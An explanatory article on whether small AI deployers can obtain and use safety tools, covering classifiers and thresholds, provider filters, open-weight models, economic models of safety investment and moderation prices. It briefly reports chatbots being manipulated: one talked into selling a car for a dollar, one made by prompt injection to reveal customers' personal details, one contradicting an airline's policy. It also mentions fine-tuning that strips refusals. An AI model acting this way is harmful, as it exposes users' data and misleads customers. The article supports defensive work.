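# Access to AI safety tools for small developers and its effect on deployed applications

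## What safety tools do and who has to supply them

AI safety tools are software and services that find, block or measure harmful behaviour in an AI application. Large technology companies build such tools for their own products and employ teams to run them. But many AI applications come from much smaller developers, such as a five-person company, a charity or a lone programmer. They take a language model that someone else trained, add instructions and a web page, and open the result to the public.

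The *model provider* is the organisation that trained the model. It can offer the model through an API, which lets an application send messages to the provider's computers and receive answers. Or it can publish the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download and run on their own machines. A model published this way is *open-weight*. The *deployer* is whoever runs the application for users, and a *small deployer* is a company, nonprofit or individual that does this without a dedicated safety team. Providers build some protection into the model and leave the rest to the deployer.

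### One message through a chatbot

A small company might run a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent and repairs. A user might write, "My landlord cut the heating again, I could kill him."

In a well-equipped application, an input classifier checks the message first. A classifier is a model that labels text as allowed or harmful, often with a score. It becomes a *guardrail* when the application uses its output to block, change or flag a message. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open models held by Mozilla and Columbia University, describes using input classifiers to keep out requests the application is not meant to serve and to stop attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. OpenAI offers developers a free classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 in thirteen categories, including violence, self-harm and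 threatening harassment.

A developer can request scores along with the model's answer, but the model answers as usual whatever the scores are. The company has to write the code that reads the scores and withholds the answer when necessary. If the application shows the answer word by word as the model generates it, the scores arrive only after the last word, when the user has already read the answer. The check can also fail and return an error instead of a score.

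The model comes next, with *built-in safeguards* that every deployer receives. Some are refusals that the provider trained into the model. Others are separate checks that run on the provider's machines. With GPT-5, OpenAI began to sort requests by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access. The checks look for hazardous information, mainly in biology and chemistry, so an angry tenant's messages would not trigger them. If the deployer attaches a scrambled identifier to each user's requests, OpenAI can block one abusive user without cutting off the others.

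An output classifier then checks the answer before the user sees it. It can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking question, but it can also flag a good refusal because the refusal mentions the harm.

The last safety tools are logging and human review. The company stores messages and scores, and queues doubtful cases for a person to check. A human reader would see at once that the tenant was venting. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends human review wherever possible and a way for users to report problems to a person who will respond, neither of which comes with the model.

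Providers differ in which safety filters they turn on by default. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, filters both prompts and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, with the default threshold at medium severity. On Google's API, comparable filters are off for Gemini 2.5 and later models unless the developer turns them on. Google's *Safety settings* attributes this to the model's "inherent safety". Separate protections against severe harms, such as child exploitation and dangerous weapons, stay on for everyone, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

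A "medium" rating from Microsoft describes how severe the content is, while one from Google describes how likely the content is to be unsafe. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though the second is arguably worse. A developer who keeps a "medium" setting when switching between the services therefore applies a different rule, perhaps without noticing.

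### Detection, false alarms and the threshold

The application blocks a message when its score is above a set value, called the *threshold*. Two rates describe how well this works. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful messages that the classifier marks as harmful, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless messages that it marks as harmful.

Suppose the tenants' chatbot receives 10,100 messages a month, of which 100 are harmful, and the company tries two thresholds. The figures are invented.

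| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Harmful messages blocked | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 2% | 90 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.5% | 70 | 30 | 50 |

Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones a hundred to one, so even with a false positive rate of 2 percent, 200 of the 290 messages blocked at the lower threshold are harmless. If someone spends two minutes reviewing each block, the work takes almost ten hours a month at the lower threshold and four at the higher one. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 wrongly blocks 150 fewer tenants but lets 20 more harmful messages through. Whether that is a good trade depends on the application, and the operator of a crisis line would judge it differently from the operator of a video game.

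OpenAI warns that rules built on particular score values may need recalibration, because it plans to keep upgrading the model that produces the scores.

### Classifiers, red teaming and evaluation suites

Of the three main kinds of tool, only classifiers act on live messages from real users. They are limited to detecting the kinds of harm somebody defined in advance, and they usually check only one message at a time.

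*Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults before others do. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes a customer who talked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. None of OpenAI's thirteen categories covers bad deals, so its classifier would probably not have flagged the exchange. A single tester might well have found the fault in an afternoon. But such a test can't measure how often ordinary users will hit the same problem, and a tester who finds no faults may only have failed to think of the right prompts. François and colleagues, writing about AI agents (systems that take actions as well as write text), add that some developers have an incentive to prefer simple red teaming because its findings are easier to fix.

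An *evaluation suite*, a fixed set of tests with software to run and score them, measures how often the chatbot gives bad answers. The company can put the same 500 questions to its chatbot before and after it rewrites the instructions or moves to a newer model, and see whether that share has gone up. A classifier looking at one message can't provide this comparison, nor can a red-teamer who tries something new each time. But a suite contains only the tests its makers thought to include. François and colleagues observe that most suites consist of single questions, while some harms build up over several steps. They imagine a banking agent that makes three transfers of $9,999 where a single transfer of $30,000 would have raised an alarm. A test that scores each step alone would pass all three, and so would a classifier that inspects them one by one.

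### Why downloaded weights start with less

A deployer who downloads a model's weights gets the refusals trained into it but has to find any other safeguards. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI told developers using these two open-weight models that in some contexts they would need extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. The refusals are also less secure than in a hosted model, because anyone with the weights can try to remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. OpenAI can't add safeguards to a downloaded model or take it back.

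| Protection | Hosted API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Provider | Provider, but fine-tuning can remove them |
| Input and output classifiers | On by default at Microsoft; adjustable filters off by default at Google; scores on request at OpenAI | Deployer |
| Monitoring for abuse, with power to cut off access | Provider, as with OpenAI's checks on GPT-5 | Deployer, if anyone |
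| Logs, user reports, human review | Deployer | Deployer |

Some of the missing parts are free to download. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight classifiers that apply a policy written by the developer, reasoning from it to a verdict. The tenants' service could therefore supply its own definition of a threat. An ordinary classifier instead learns from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the policy behind the labels. Reasoning from a policy takes computing power and adds delay. The smaller classifier is a fine-tuned version of the smaller gpt-oss model, which needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, so a company running the classifier alongside that model needs roughly twice as much. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better. In some of OpenAI's own launches, this kind of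 safety reasoning has used as much as 16 percent of total computing power, which gives some idea of how much a well-funded deployer can spend on it.

A deployer of downloaded weights can also send its text to a hosted moderation service, but this passes users' messages to an outside company, which the deployer may have wanted to avoid. François and colleagues stress that with open weights, a developer who controls every layer is less exposed to unexpected model updates. With enough skill, such a deployer could be better protected than a careless customer of a hosted API.

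### A safe model in an unsafe application

*AI Safety* (2026) separates failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight through which it acts. Those weaknesses can make an application unsafe even when its model is excellent. In CoSAI's worked example, a customer-service chatbot is connected to a database of personal details. An attacker uses *prompt injection*, text that the model mistakes for a command, to make the chatbot reveal them. A typical content filter would miss the leak because it screens for categories such as hate and violence, not for customers' names and phone numbers.

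CoSAI divides the blame among four parties. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting it. The cloud platform is responsible for the isolation that limits the damage. The application developer is responsible for guardrails and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is responsible for deciding which data the chatbot could reach and for having a plan for when things go wrong. In a small company, the developer and the deploying organisation are often the same person.

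An application can fail without an attacker. CoSAI also cites an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the airline's bereavement policy.

For the same reason, a provider's good test results carry over only partly to applications built on its model. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and answers, and that their scores often fail to predict behaviour in deployment, where much depends on who is using the system and why. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) adds audit evidence that a model's output changed with modality and with access to web search, differences that an accuracy test through the API would miss. Somebody therefore has to test the finished application. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes a way to do this but warns that such testing may shift the burden away from the developers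 of the most advanced models. That concern is fair, because treating safety as the application's responsibility gives more work to small developers, who have the fewest people to do it.

### Four barriers

A small deployer may be unable to use a safety tool even if it works well. The most obvious obstacle is cost, which includes the hardware needed to run a "free" classifier.

Some tools also require permission, which developers cannot buy. OpenAI's image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is open only to approved organisations. Developers need Microsoft's approval to use PhotoDNA, a program that recognises known CSAM images.

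Developers also need the skill and time to use safety tools. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone with full access to the free classifier asks how to choose a threshold, and whether a sexual-content score above 50 percent means pornography or "a woman in a short skirt". This is one anecdote, but free access did not remove the difficulty in this case. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products such as its own Copilot, which require the least expertise, and to leave custom models to those with deep knowledge. The advice is sensible, though Microsoft has a commercial interest in it, and it is of little use to someone whose business is building a new product.

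The fourth barrier is that a tool may not suit the deployer's language or use. Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. The filters may work in others, such as Polish or Swahili, but Microsoft tells customers to check for themselves, which again takes skill and time.

In *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech*, Jernite lists much the same problems: small developers lack the resources to build tools, find that ready-made ones don't suit their needs, and sometimes cannot get them at all. The essay marked the launch of ROOST, which builds open safety tools and is a partner of Jernite's employer, Hugging Face. The essay contains no measurements, but the developers at the Columbia meeting raised similar complaints.

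### The security poverty line

The same argument arose earlier in computer security, where the specialist Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" in 2011 for the level below which an organisation cannot secure itself properly. Nather and Ellis (2013) discussed ways of coping below that line in a conference talk, *Living Below the Security Poverty Line*. Herr, Morgus and colleagues (2022), in *Buying down risk*, write that organisations below the line lack budget, expertise, capability or influence. Without influence, a small customer cannot make a supplier fix a product, just as a small deployer cannot make one add support for Swahili. Herr and colleagues also warn that money or free expertise alone may not lift an organisation over the line. They cite a British survey by the security firm Duo in which 36 percent of small and medium-sized firms placed themselves below it in 2019.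 Because the firms assessed themselves, the figure is a rough guide at best.

In a later talk, summarised by Jisc, the British universities' technology body, Nather said that open-source software is not free once an organisation counts the people who install and run it. The talk also cited a survey that asked security experts for the minimum set of tools, and their lists ranged from four items to thirty-one.

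Nather argues that small organisations have worse protection and that their insecurity, like pollution, endangers everyone. These two claims need separate evidence. Herr and colleagues support the second with the break-in at the retailer Target, where attackers entered through a small heating contractor and reached the card details of millions of customers.

For AI applications, the first claim raises the questions of whether small deployers have worse safety tools and whether they use the ones they have. The second claim is harder to apply, because a badly guarded chatbot does not usually give attackers a way into a well-guarded one. If small deployers handled a twentieth of all messages and let through three times as much harm per message as large ones, total harm would be 10 percent higher than if they matched the large ones. That assumes users stay where they are. If people refused by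 a strict application move to a lax one, which is known as *displacement*, the small deployers' share of harmful requests could be far above a twentieth, and some of the large companies' safety spending would only move misuse elsewhere.

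## Economic models of unequal safety spending

Nather's comparison of insecurity with pollution fits some AI harms better than others. If a small company's chatbot gives bad advice about rent, only its own users suffer, but if it explains how to make a nerve agent, every other chatbot's refusal to do so loses much of its value. Simple economic models distinguish these cases. They contain no data on real deployers, but they show when one company's lack of safety tools would affect everyone else.

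### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian considers a computer system that several parties maintain. Each party chooses how much effort to make and pays for it alone, but all of them benefit when the system works. Varian compares this to a wall that defends a city. In the *total effort* case, safety depends on the sum of the builders' work. In the *weakest link* case, the wall varies in height and safety depends on its lowest stretch. In the *best shot* case, the city has several walls and safety depends only on the highest one.

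In Varian's model, each party adds effort until the next unit would cost more than the extra safety is worth to it, so its choice depends on its ratio of benefit to cost. The model has no budgets, so a deployer that can afford little is represented as one with a low ratio, either because it loses little from a failure or because it pays more than others for the same protection.

In this invented example, a working system is worth 8 to a large company and 2 to a small one. Each unit of effort costs either company 1, and x units give the system a probability of 1 − e^(−x) of working. On its own, the large company would choose enough effort for an 87.5 percent chance of a working system, and the small one enough for a 50 percent chance. The last column shows what happens if a free tool halves the small company's cost of effort.

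| Case | Companies choose separately | Best joint result | Companies choose separately, with the free tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 87.5% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Best shot | 87.5% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Weakest link | 50% | 80% | 75% |

In the total-effort and best-shot cases, the small company does nothing and relies on the large one, which economists call *free riding*. Its low spending does little damage, and the free tool changes nothing because the large company still makes all the effort. In the weakest-link case, the large company makes only as much effort as the small one, because any more would achieve nothing. In this case, the tool raises the probability from 50 to 75 percent.

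The weakest-link shortfall comes entirely from inequality between the parties. Varian shows that any number of parties with the same costs and benefits can reach the best joint level without help. When costs differ, each new party may have the highest costs, so a weakest-link system tends to become less reliable as it grows.

Inequality also gives the large company a selfish reason to help the small one. Moving from 50 to 80 percent would leave the large company 1.48 better off, net of its own extra effort, and the small company 0.32 worse off. The large company could cover that loss and still gain 1.16. It has no such reason in the other two cases.

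Varian does not discuss AI, so matching the cases to AI harms is a matter of judgement. Best shot fits protections that others can copy. One good open-weight classifier can serve thousands of applications, and so can a refusal that a provider trains into a widely used model. Total effort fits a shared collection of attack prompts, to which each developer adds a few. Weakest link fits information that is hard to take back once released, such as the nerve agent recipe or a private person's address, because other chatbots' refusals achieve little if even one chatbot reveals it.

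Many everyday failures fit none of the three models. When the tenants' chatbot gives the wrong notice period for an eviction, no other deployer's effort could have helped. Better tools would still protect that company's users, but the case for them doesn't depend on any effect on other companies.

### The weakest target

*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) adds a case called the *weakest target*. An attacker strikes whichever party has the least protection and leaves the others unharmed, whereas with a weakest link, one breach hurts everybody. The paper's example is a spammer who needs some computers to send messages from and doesn't care whose they are. Someone who wants a phishing email written is in much the same position, because any chatbot that will write it is good enough.

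The parties in this game can buy protection, which stops attacks, or self-insurance, such as a backup, which reduces the loss from a successful attack. Each party wants to spend just enough on protection to avoid being the least protected. If the lowest level is 30 percent, a party at that level gains by moving to 32 percent, which leaves another party with the lowest level. These increases never settle at a stable level. If everyone reached full protection and the attacker could still get in, they would all prefer to drop back to zero and save the money.

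In a second version of the game, full protection defeats the attacker, and everyone protects fully if protection costs each of them no more than self-insurance. If it costs even one party more, that party insures itself instead and the attacker targets it, so the others cut their protection to just above its level. A single deployer that can't afford good tools could therefore make its well-funded competitors less careful.

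In the game, the weakest party is the one that suffers the attack, so it has a strong reason to improve. When a chatbot writes a phishing email, the recipient suffers instead, and the deployer may even gain a paying subscriber. Deployers of AI applications are therefore probably under less pressure to improve.

The best joint outcome also changes when the victims are outsiders. Grossklags and colleagues find that a planner who cared only about the players would often leave one of them unprotected as a decoy and let the rest spend almost nothing. This would not protect outsiders, such as people who receive phishing emails written by a decoy chatbot.

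### Adding up the harm

For misuse of this kind, total harm is a sum over deployers:

harm = sum of (harmful attempts × share not blocked)

In a hypothetical example, large deployers see 90,000 harmful attempts and block 90 percent, while small deployers see 10,000 and block 50 percent. The large deployers let through 9,000 attempts and the small ones 5,000. Small deployers therefore account for 36 percent of the harm, although they handle only a tenth of the attempts.

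If half of the attempts against large deployers move to small ones, the large deployers let through 4,500 of the remaining 45,000, and the small ones let through 27,500 of 55,000. Total harm more than doubles, to 32,000, although nobody's filters have changed. The table shows how much of this harm the small deployers would prevent with better protection.

| Share that small deployers block | Harm if nobody moves | Harm if half of the large deployers' attempts move |
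|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14,000 | 32,000 |
| 80% | 11,000 | 15,500 |

Raising the small deployers' rate to 80 percent prevents 3,000 harmful answers if no attempts move and 16,500 if half of the large deployers' attempts move. Raising the large deployers' rate from 90 to 95 percent instead prevents 4,500 if none move and 2,250 if half do. The two improvements prevent the same number when about 5 percent of the large deployers' attempts move. If both improvements cost the same, a fairly small amount of displacement is therefore enough to make small deployers the better place for the next safety tool.

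Stricter filters at large deployers can increase total harm if they drive users to deployers with weaker filters. An attempt is ten times as likely to succeed at a deployer that blocks 50 percent of attempts as at one that blocks 95 percent. If more than 10,000 of the 90,000 attempts move because of the new filters, total harm rises above the original 14,000.

The formula counts every harmful answer equally, though a small deployer's model may be weaker and its answers less useful to a criminal. It also assumes that people who want to misuse a chatbot can find one with weak safeguards. Only data from live applications can show how many of them actually switch to such a chatbot.

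### A safety rule that lowers safety

Most small deployers also depend on a provider that makes its safety decisions first. Varian shows why this order matters. In the total effort case, a system might be worth 3 to the provider and 2 to the deployer. If they choose at the same time, the provider does all the work and the system functions with a probability of 67 percent. If the provider chooses first, it does nothing, because it knows that the deployer will then raise the probability to 50 percent on its own.

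Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a safety rule can create the same temptation. They model a provider and a *specialist*, a company that adapts the provider's model to a particular use. The provider sets the model's initial level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each pays for the safety it adds, and the cost grows with the square of the amount.

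Suppose that each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 4, that the companies split this equally, and that adding y units costs y². The specialist moves last. It earns 2 for each unit it adds, so its net gain from adding y units is 2y − y². This is greatest when y is 1, so it adds one unit whatever the provider has done. The provider expects this. If it supplies x units, final safety is x + 1 and its profit is 2(x + 1) − x², which is greatest when x is 1. Final safety is therefore 2, and each company makes a profit of 3.

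A regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 1.6, which is below the existing level of 2. The provider can then supply no safety at all, because the specialist will add all 1.6 units itself. This costs the specialist 2.56 out of its 3.2 share of the revenue, and the remaining profit of 0.64 is still better than giving up the product. The provider also receives 3.2 and spends nothing. That is more than the 3 it earned before the rule, so it stops supplying safety, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

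Without the rule, a provider that supplied nothing would have earned only 2, because the specialist would have added just its usual one unit. The rule guarantees that somebody else will do the work. In this example, a floor below 1.5 has no effect, any floor between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety, and one above 2 raises it.

| Floor on provider | Floor on specialist | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
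|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 6.63 | 0 |
| 2 | None | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A strict safety floor on the specialist alone produces a safe product, but the provider contributes just enough to keep the specialist from quitting. Floors on both companies make the product equally safe and leave each company with a higher profit than it had with no rule. Both would have liked to invest this much from the start, but neither could trust the other to do so, because each pays the full cost of its own work and receives only half of the revenue it creates.

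The fixed half share is a simplification. Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the share after the regulator announces the rule and before anyone invests. In their example, safety is 0.5 without regulation and the floor is 0.49. The provider's share that maximises joint profit rises from 50 to about 88 percent, and safety still falls. They also prove that for every fixed share, some floor lowers safety, unless one company takes all the revenue. The risk is smaller when the provider's share is smaller. If its share in the worked example were a quarter, only floors between 1.75 and 2 would lower safety.

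The same formulas can describe a small specialist with higher safety costs. If its cost is 4y² instead of y², it adds only 0.25 units of safety, bringing the product's total to 1.25. A floor of 0.8 then lowers safety to 0.8, a fall of 36 percent, and cuts the specialist's profit from 2.25 to zero. In the original example, no floor could lower safety by more than 25 percent. A weak rule can therefore reduce safety by a larger percentage when safety work costs the specialist more.

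These results assume that customers notice safety and pay for it, which is doubtful when the harm falls on outsiders. Laufer and colleagues partly relax this assumption in a second version of the model, where companies invest in performance as well as safety. In one example with a provider and three specialists, a minimum safety requirement for the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three products. The model also fits negotiated partnerships better than it fits a five-person company that pays the provider's list price.

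### When deployers compete

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that serves several competing companies, such as travel agencies with chatbots that might give customers bad legal advice. The provider invests in safety, then negotiates a fee with each company. The companies do their own safety work and then compete for customers. In this model, weak safety rules never backfire.

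The difference begins with the cost function. A company's cost of serving a customer is

a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets how expensive accidents are. The amount of the company's own safety data is *k*, and the amount of the provider's is *n*. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps less with a specific task. If ρ is one half, 2,500 of the provider's examples help as much as 50 of the company's own. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents become rarer as the data grows.

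Each additional example costs a company the same but helps it less than the one before, so every company has a target and adds to the provider's data until it reaches that target. If the target is 100 examples and the provider's data is worth 50, the company adds 50. If the provider's data is worth only 25, the company adds 75, and customers get the same safety.

This topping up is the main reason why a safety floor doesn't backfire in Tsoy's model. The specialist in the earlier model adds a fixed amount, so a provider that cuts its own safety work ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. That loss deters the provider from cutting back until a weak floor removes it. Tsoy's companies make up any shortfall from their target with or without a rule, so a floor raises safety if it is above that target and otherwise changes nothing.

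The timing of the negotiations also matters. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, so if it leaves more work to its customers, they have less to gain from the model and pay less for it. Tsoy attributes the backfiring result partly to the lack of a direct model of bargaining. This is a little unfair, because Laufer and colleagues do include bargaining. However, they place it before the investments, so the fee can't be lowered if the provider then does too little.

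Tsoy finds that competing companies tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, and it ignores what the rivals lose. When ten companies sell fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1), a cut in costs is worth four times as much to the company that makes it as to the industry. If β is 1, each company's target is then twice the level that would maximise industry profit.

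This "overinvestment" does not mean the public gets too much safety, because Tsoy's main measures count company profits and the value customers get from what they buy, but leave out the harm that accidents do to those customers. A second effect of competition is that each company has fewer sales and therefore less reason to invest. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) are less optimistic about competition, and find in *AI Safety and Competition* that it can push companies to deploy AI earlier than is good for society.

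The provider tends to spend too little because it pays for all of its safety data but recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it serves 100 companies, each with a target of 100, that data costs everyone the same, and that the provider captures half of what its customers gain. The best amount for the industry would be 2,500 examples, but the provider collects 625. The companies make up the difference, so safety does not suffer, but the total rises from 7,500 examples to 8,125 because each company duplicates work the provider could have done once.

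### What the symmetric model leaves out

The companies in Tsoy's model are all the same size and have the same costs, so none of them represents a small deployer. An appendix allows them to differ in size and in the cost of accidents, but they all still pay the same price for safety data. The model therefore doesn't cover the case where a small company pays more than a large one for the same protection.

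Even so, the appendix shows how size alone puts small companies at a disadvantage. Safety data is a fixed expense that a large company spreads over many customers. If β is 1, the target amount of data grows with the square root of sales. A company with a hundredth of the usual sales would aim for 10 instead of 100, and its accidents would cost ten times as much per customer.

In the example, however, the provider's 625 examples are worth 25 to every customer. The tiny company adds nothing and still gets 25, well above the target of 10 it would have paid to reach on its own. This is the best argument in these models for built-in safeguards. If the tiny company switched to an open-weight model without comparable safety work, it would fall back to 10.

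Cheaper tools can make the smallest company less safe in this model, a consequence Tsoy does not discuss. Suppose the price of safety data halves for every company but not for the provider. The usual safety target rises from 100 to 141. Because its customers can now do the work more cheaply themselves, the provider cuts its own data from 625 examples to about 156, which provide a safety level of 12.5. Most companies end up safer, but the tiny one's safety falls from 25 to its new target of 14.

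These numbers are not a forecast, but they show that cheap tools and built-in safeguards can be substitutes, and that a deployer too small to use the tools may be worse off when a provider relies on its customers to use them. A discount for the tiny company alone would avoid this problem, but the price it pays would have to fall by more than 84 percent before the company added anything to the provider's 25.

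### Safety demands and new companies

Unequal demands for safety also affect who can enter the market. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) analyze a market in which an established AI company and a newcomer each train a model. Each company splits its data between training for performance and training for safety. These aims partly conflict, since a model that learns to refuse dangerous questions may also hedge on harmless ones. The established company must meet a stricter safety standard because the public and regulators watch it more closely. The newcomer can enter once it has enough data to match the established company's performance.

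The looser safety standard gives the newcomer an advantage. Even if the established company has unlimited data, its safety obligations keep its performance below the maximum, so the newcomer can catch up with a limited amount. When the established company's data is large but finite, the amount the newcomer needs grows more slowly than that data. Over a middle range, a sixteenfold increase in the established company's data raises the newcomer's requirement only about eightfold, based on a figure estimated from real language models. Beyond that range, the requirement stops growing.

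The advantage shrinks quickly as the newcomer's standard approaches the established company's. It depends on the gap between the performance each could reach with unlimited data under its own standard. Halving a wide gap multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight, and halving it again multiplies that larger amount by about fifteen. If the standards were equal, a newcomer could not match a rival with unlimited data.

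Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that closer scrutiny of dominant companies can encourage competition, but they warn of a "race to the bottom for safety" as newcomers exploit the looser standard applied to them. Regulators who exempt small companies therefore get more competition but also more violations. In Tsoy's model, more safety data reduces accidents without making the product less useful, so this conflict does not arise.

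The results apply to companies that train models, and Jagadeesan and colleagues note that they leave out downstream companies. A small deployer on a hosted API doesn't need to gather enough data to rival OpenAI. But part of the reasoning still applies to it. A filter with many false positives annoys legitimate users, so a deployer without one can offer a product that refuses fewer of their requests. Such a deployer may therefore turn down a filter even if it is free and the deployer has the skill to use it.

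### Making the provider or the deployer responsible

In the total effort case, Varian finds that the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply should pay for the harm a failure does to others. Lawyers and economists call that party the *least-cost avoider*. The provider is usually the least-cost avoider for a flaw in a model that a thousand applications share, because it can fix the flaw once. If a chatbot has needless access to a customer database, the least-cost avoider is the deployer, which can simply remove the access.

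In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that dividing existing liability between the provider and its customers changes only the fee, because the provider passes its share on to them. Additional liability gives companies more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the business less profitable and so less worth investing in. The first effect is larger if safety work can prevent most of the accidents.

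A minimum standard for the provider looks better for small deployers. In the example with 100 companies, requiring the provider to collect 2,500 examples would lead ordinary companies to do less themselves, leaving their safety unchanged. The tiny company's safety would double from 25 to 50 at no direct cost to it. Laufer and colleagues also favour including the provider, because a minimum standard for both provider and deployer avoids the backfiring and leaves both better off. In either model, the provider leaves the market if the standard is too strict.

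Weakest-link harms need a different rule, because making one party pay doesn't get the others to put in more effort. Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and a company pays only if it fails to meet that standard. In the first example of this section, the best standard is the effort that gives an 80 percent chance of success. The small company would meet it to avoid paying for the large company's losses. But this would leave the small company with a loss of about 0.01, so it would do slightly better to close, an option that Varian's model does not include. If a free tool halved its cost of effort, the small company could meet the same standard and keep a profit of 0.80.

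## What published prices show about cost

OpenAI and the French AI company Mistral each offer a free hosted classifier for checking text, similar to the tool that kept the small company in business in the negligence example. The classifier runs on the supplier's machines, so the application sends it text and gets back scores or a verdict. Amazon, Microsoft and Google charge about a tenth of a cent or less per exchange for theirs. Price lists can show whether a small deployer could afford a tool, but not whether it uses one.

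### Prices and free allowances

Suppliers measure text in different units, so comparing their prices requires a standard exchange. AWS's *Model Pricing*, the price list for Amazon's AI service Bedrock, provides one in its example of a customer-support chatbot whose users write 200 characters and get answers of 1,500. Amazon charges by the *text unit* of up to 1,000 characters and rounds up, so the question counts as one unit and the answer as two. Microsoft's "text record" works the same way. Google charges by the *token*, a fragment of a word that averages about four characters in English, so the same exchange is roughly 425 tokens.

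| Service | Free allowance | Price beyond it | 10,100 exchanges a month | 1 million exchanges a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | All use, within rate limits | – | $0 | $0 |
| Mistral Moderation 2 | All use | – | $0 | $0 |
| Google Model Armor | 2 million tokens a month | $0.10 per million tokens | $0.23 | $42 |
| Amazon Bedrock content filter | None listed | $0.15 per 1,000 text units | $4.55 | $450 |
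| Azure AI Content Safety | 5,000 text records a month | $0.38 per 1,000 text records | $11.51 | $1,140 |

The tenants' chatbot has the smaller volume. Its operator would pay less than $12 a month for any of these services, so price alone can hardly explain why such a chatbot would lack a classifier.

The free Mistral classifier is listed in Mistral's *Pricing*, and Google's rates come from Google Cloud's *Model Armor*. The paid Azure rate comes from Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, a guide to managing Azure costs. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety pricing*, the price depends on a customer's agreement with the company, so large customers may pay less than the table shows. A five-person company probably has little bargaining power.

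A deployer may need more than one filter. Amazon charges another $0.15 per 1,000 units to block topics the deployer has ruled out, such as investment advice from the tenants' chatbot, which brings the bill for a million exchanges to $900. Blocking a list of words is free. Checking whether an answer agrees with a source document costs $0.10 per 1,000 units, but Amazon also counts the document's text. If the document is a 5,000-character lease, each exchange uses seven units and a million exchanges cost $700, which is more than the content filter costs despite the lower rate.

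Amazon also sells a cheaper content filter through a newer API, at $0.07 per 1,000 units. This filter doesn't detect prompt attacks, and adding that detection costs another $0.08, for the usual total of $0.15. A developer can save money by checking only users' messages for attacks, which brings the cost of a million exchanges to $290.

Some European customers pay more for the content filter. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, a separate European price list, lists it at about €0.26 per 1,000 units, or €776 for a million exchanges. Even at one dollar to the euro, that is 72 percent above the main price.

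The free services also have limits. According to OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?*, moderation requests don't count towards monthly usage limits. But OpenAI's *omni-moderation* lists separate limits, starting at 5,000 requests a day on the free tier and 10,000 on the first paid tier. An application that checks each question and answer separately can handle 75,000 exchanges in a 30-day month on the free tier. A million exchanges a month would take about 67,000 requests a day, which requires at least the second paid tier.

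OpenAI raises an account's tier as the customer uses and spends more on the API. A company whose chatbot runs on an OpenAI model will move up through ordinary use, but one that runs an open-weight model may have no other reason to buy API credit. In *Rate limits for omni-moderation based on tier?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer limited to 10,000 requests a day needs about ten times as many and is willing to add $50 of unneeded credit to reach a higher tier. In another thread, *Moderation API always returns 429*, a developer gets an error after sending the single word "hello" and suspects that the account needs prepaid credit. These are only two anecdotes, but they concern the developers whose models come without filters.

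Azure's free allowance covers 1,666 standard exchanges a month. When a customer reaches the limit, Microsoft stops the service instead of charging for more. If a developer hasn't planned for this, their chatbot may stop working or keep running without its filter.

### Filters that come with the model

A deployer that uses a hosted model may not need to buy a separate classifier. Microsoft's default filters apply to all the models in Foundry, its catalogue of hosted models, so a deployer that changes no settings has a working guardrail from the first day. For its OpenAI text models, Microsoft also checks prompts for attempts to get around the rules and checks answers for copyrighted text and code.

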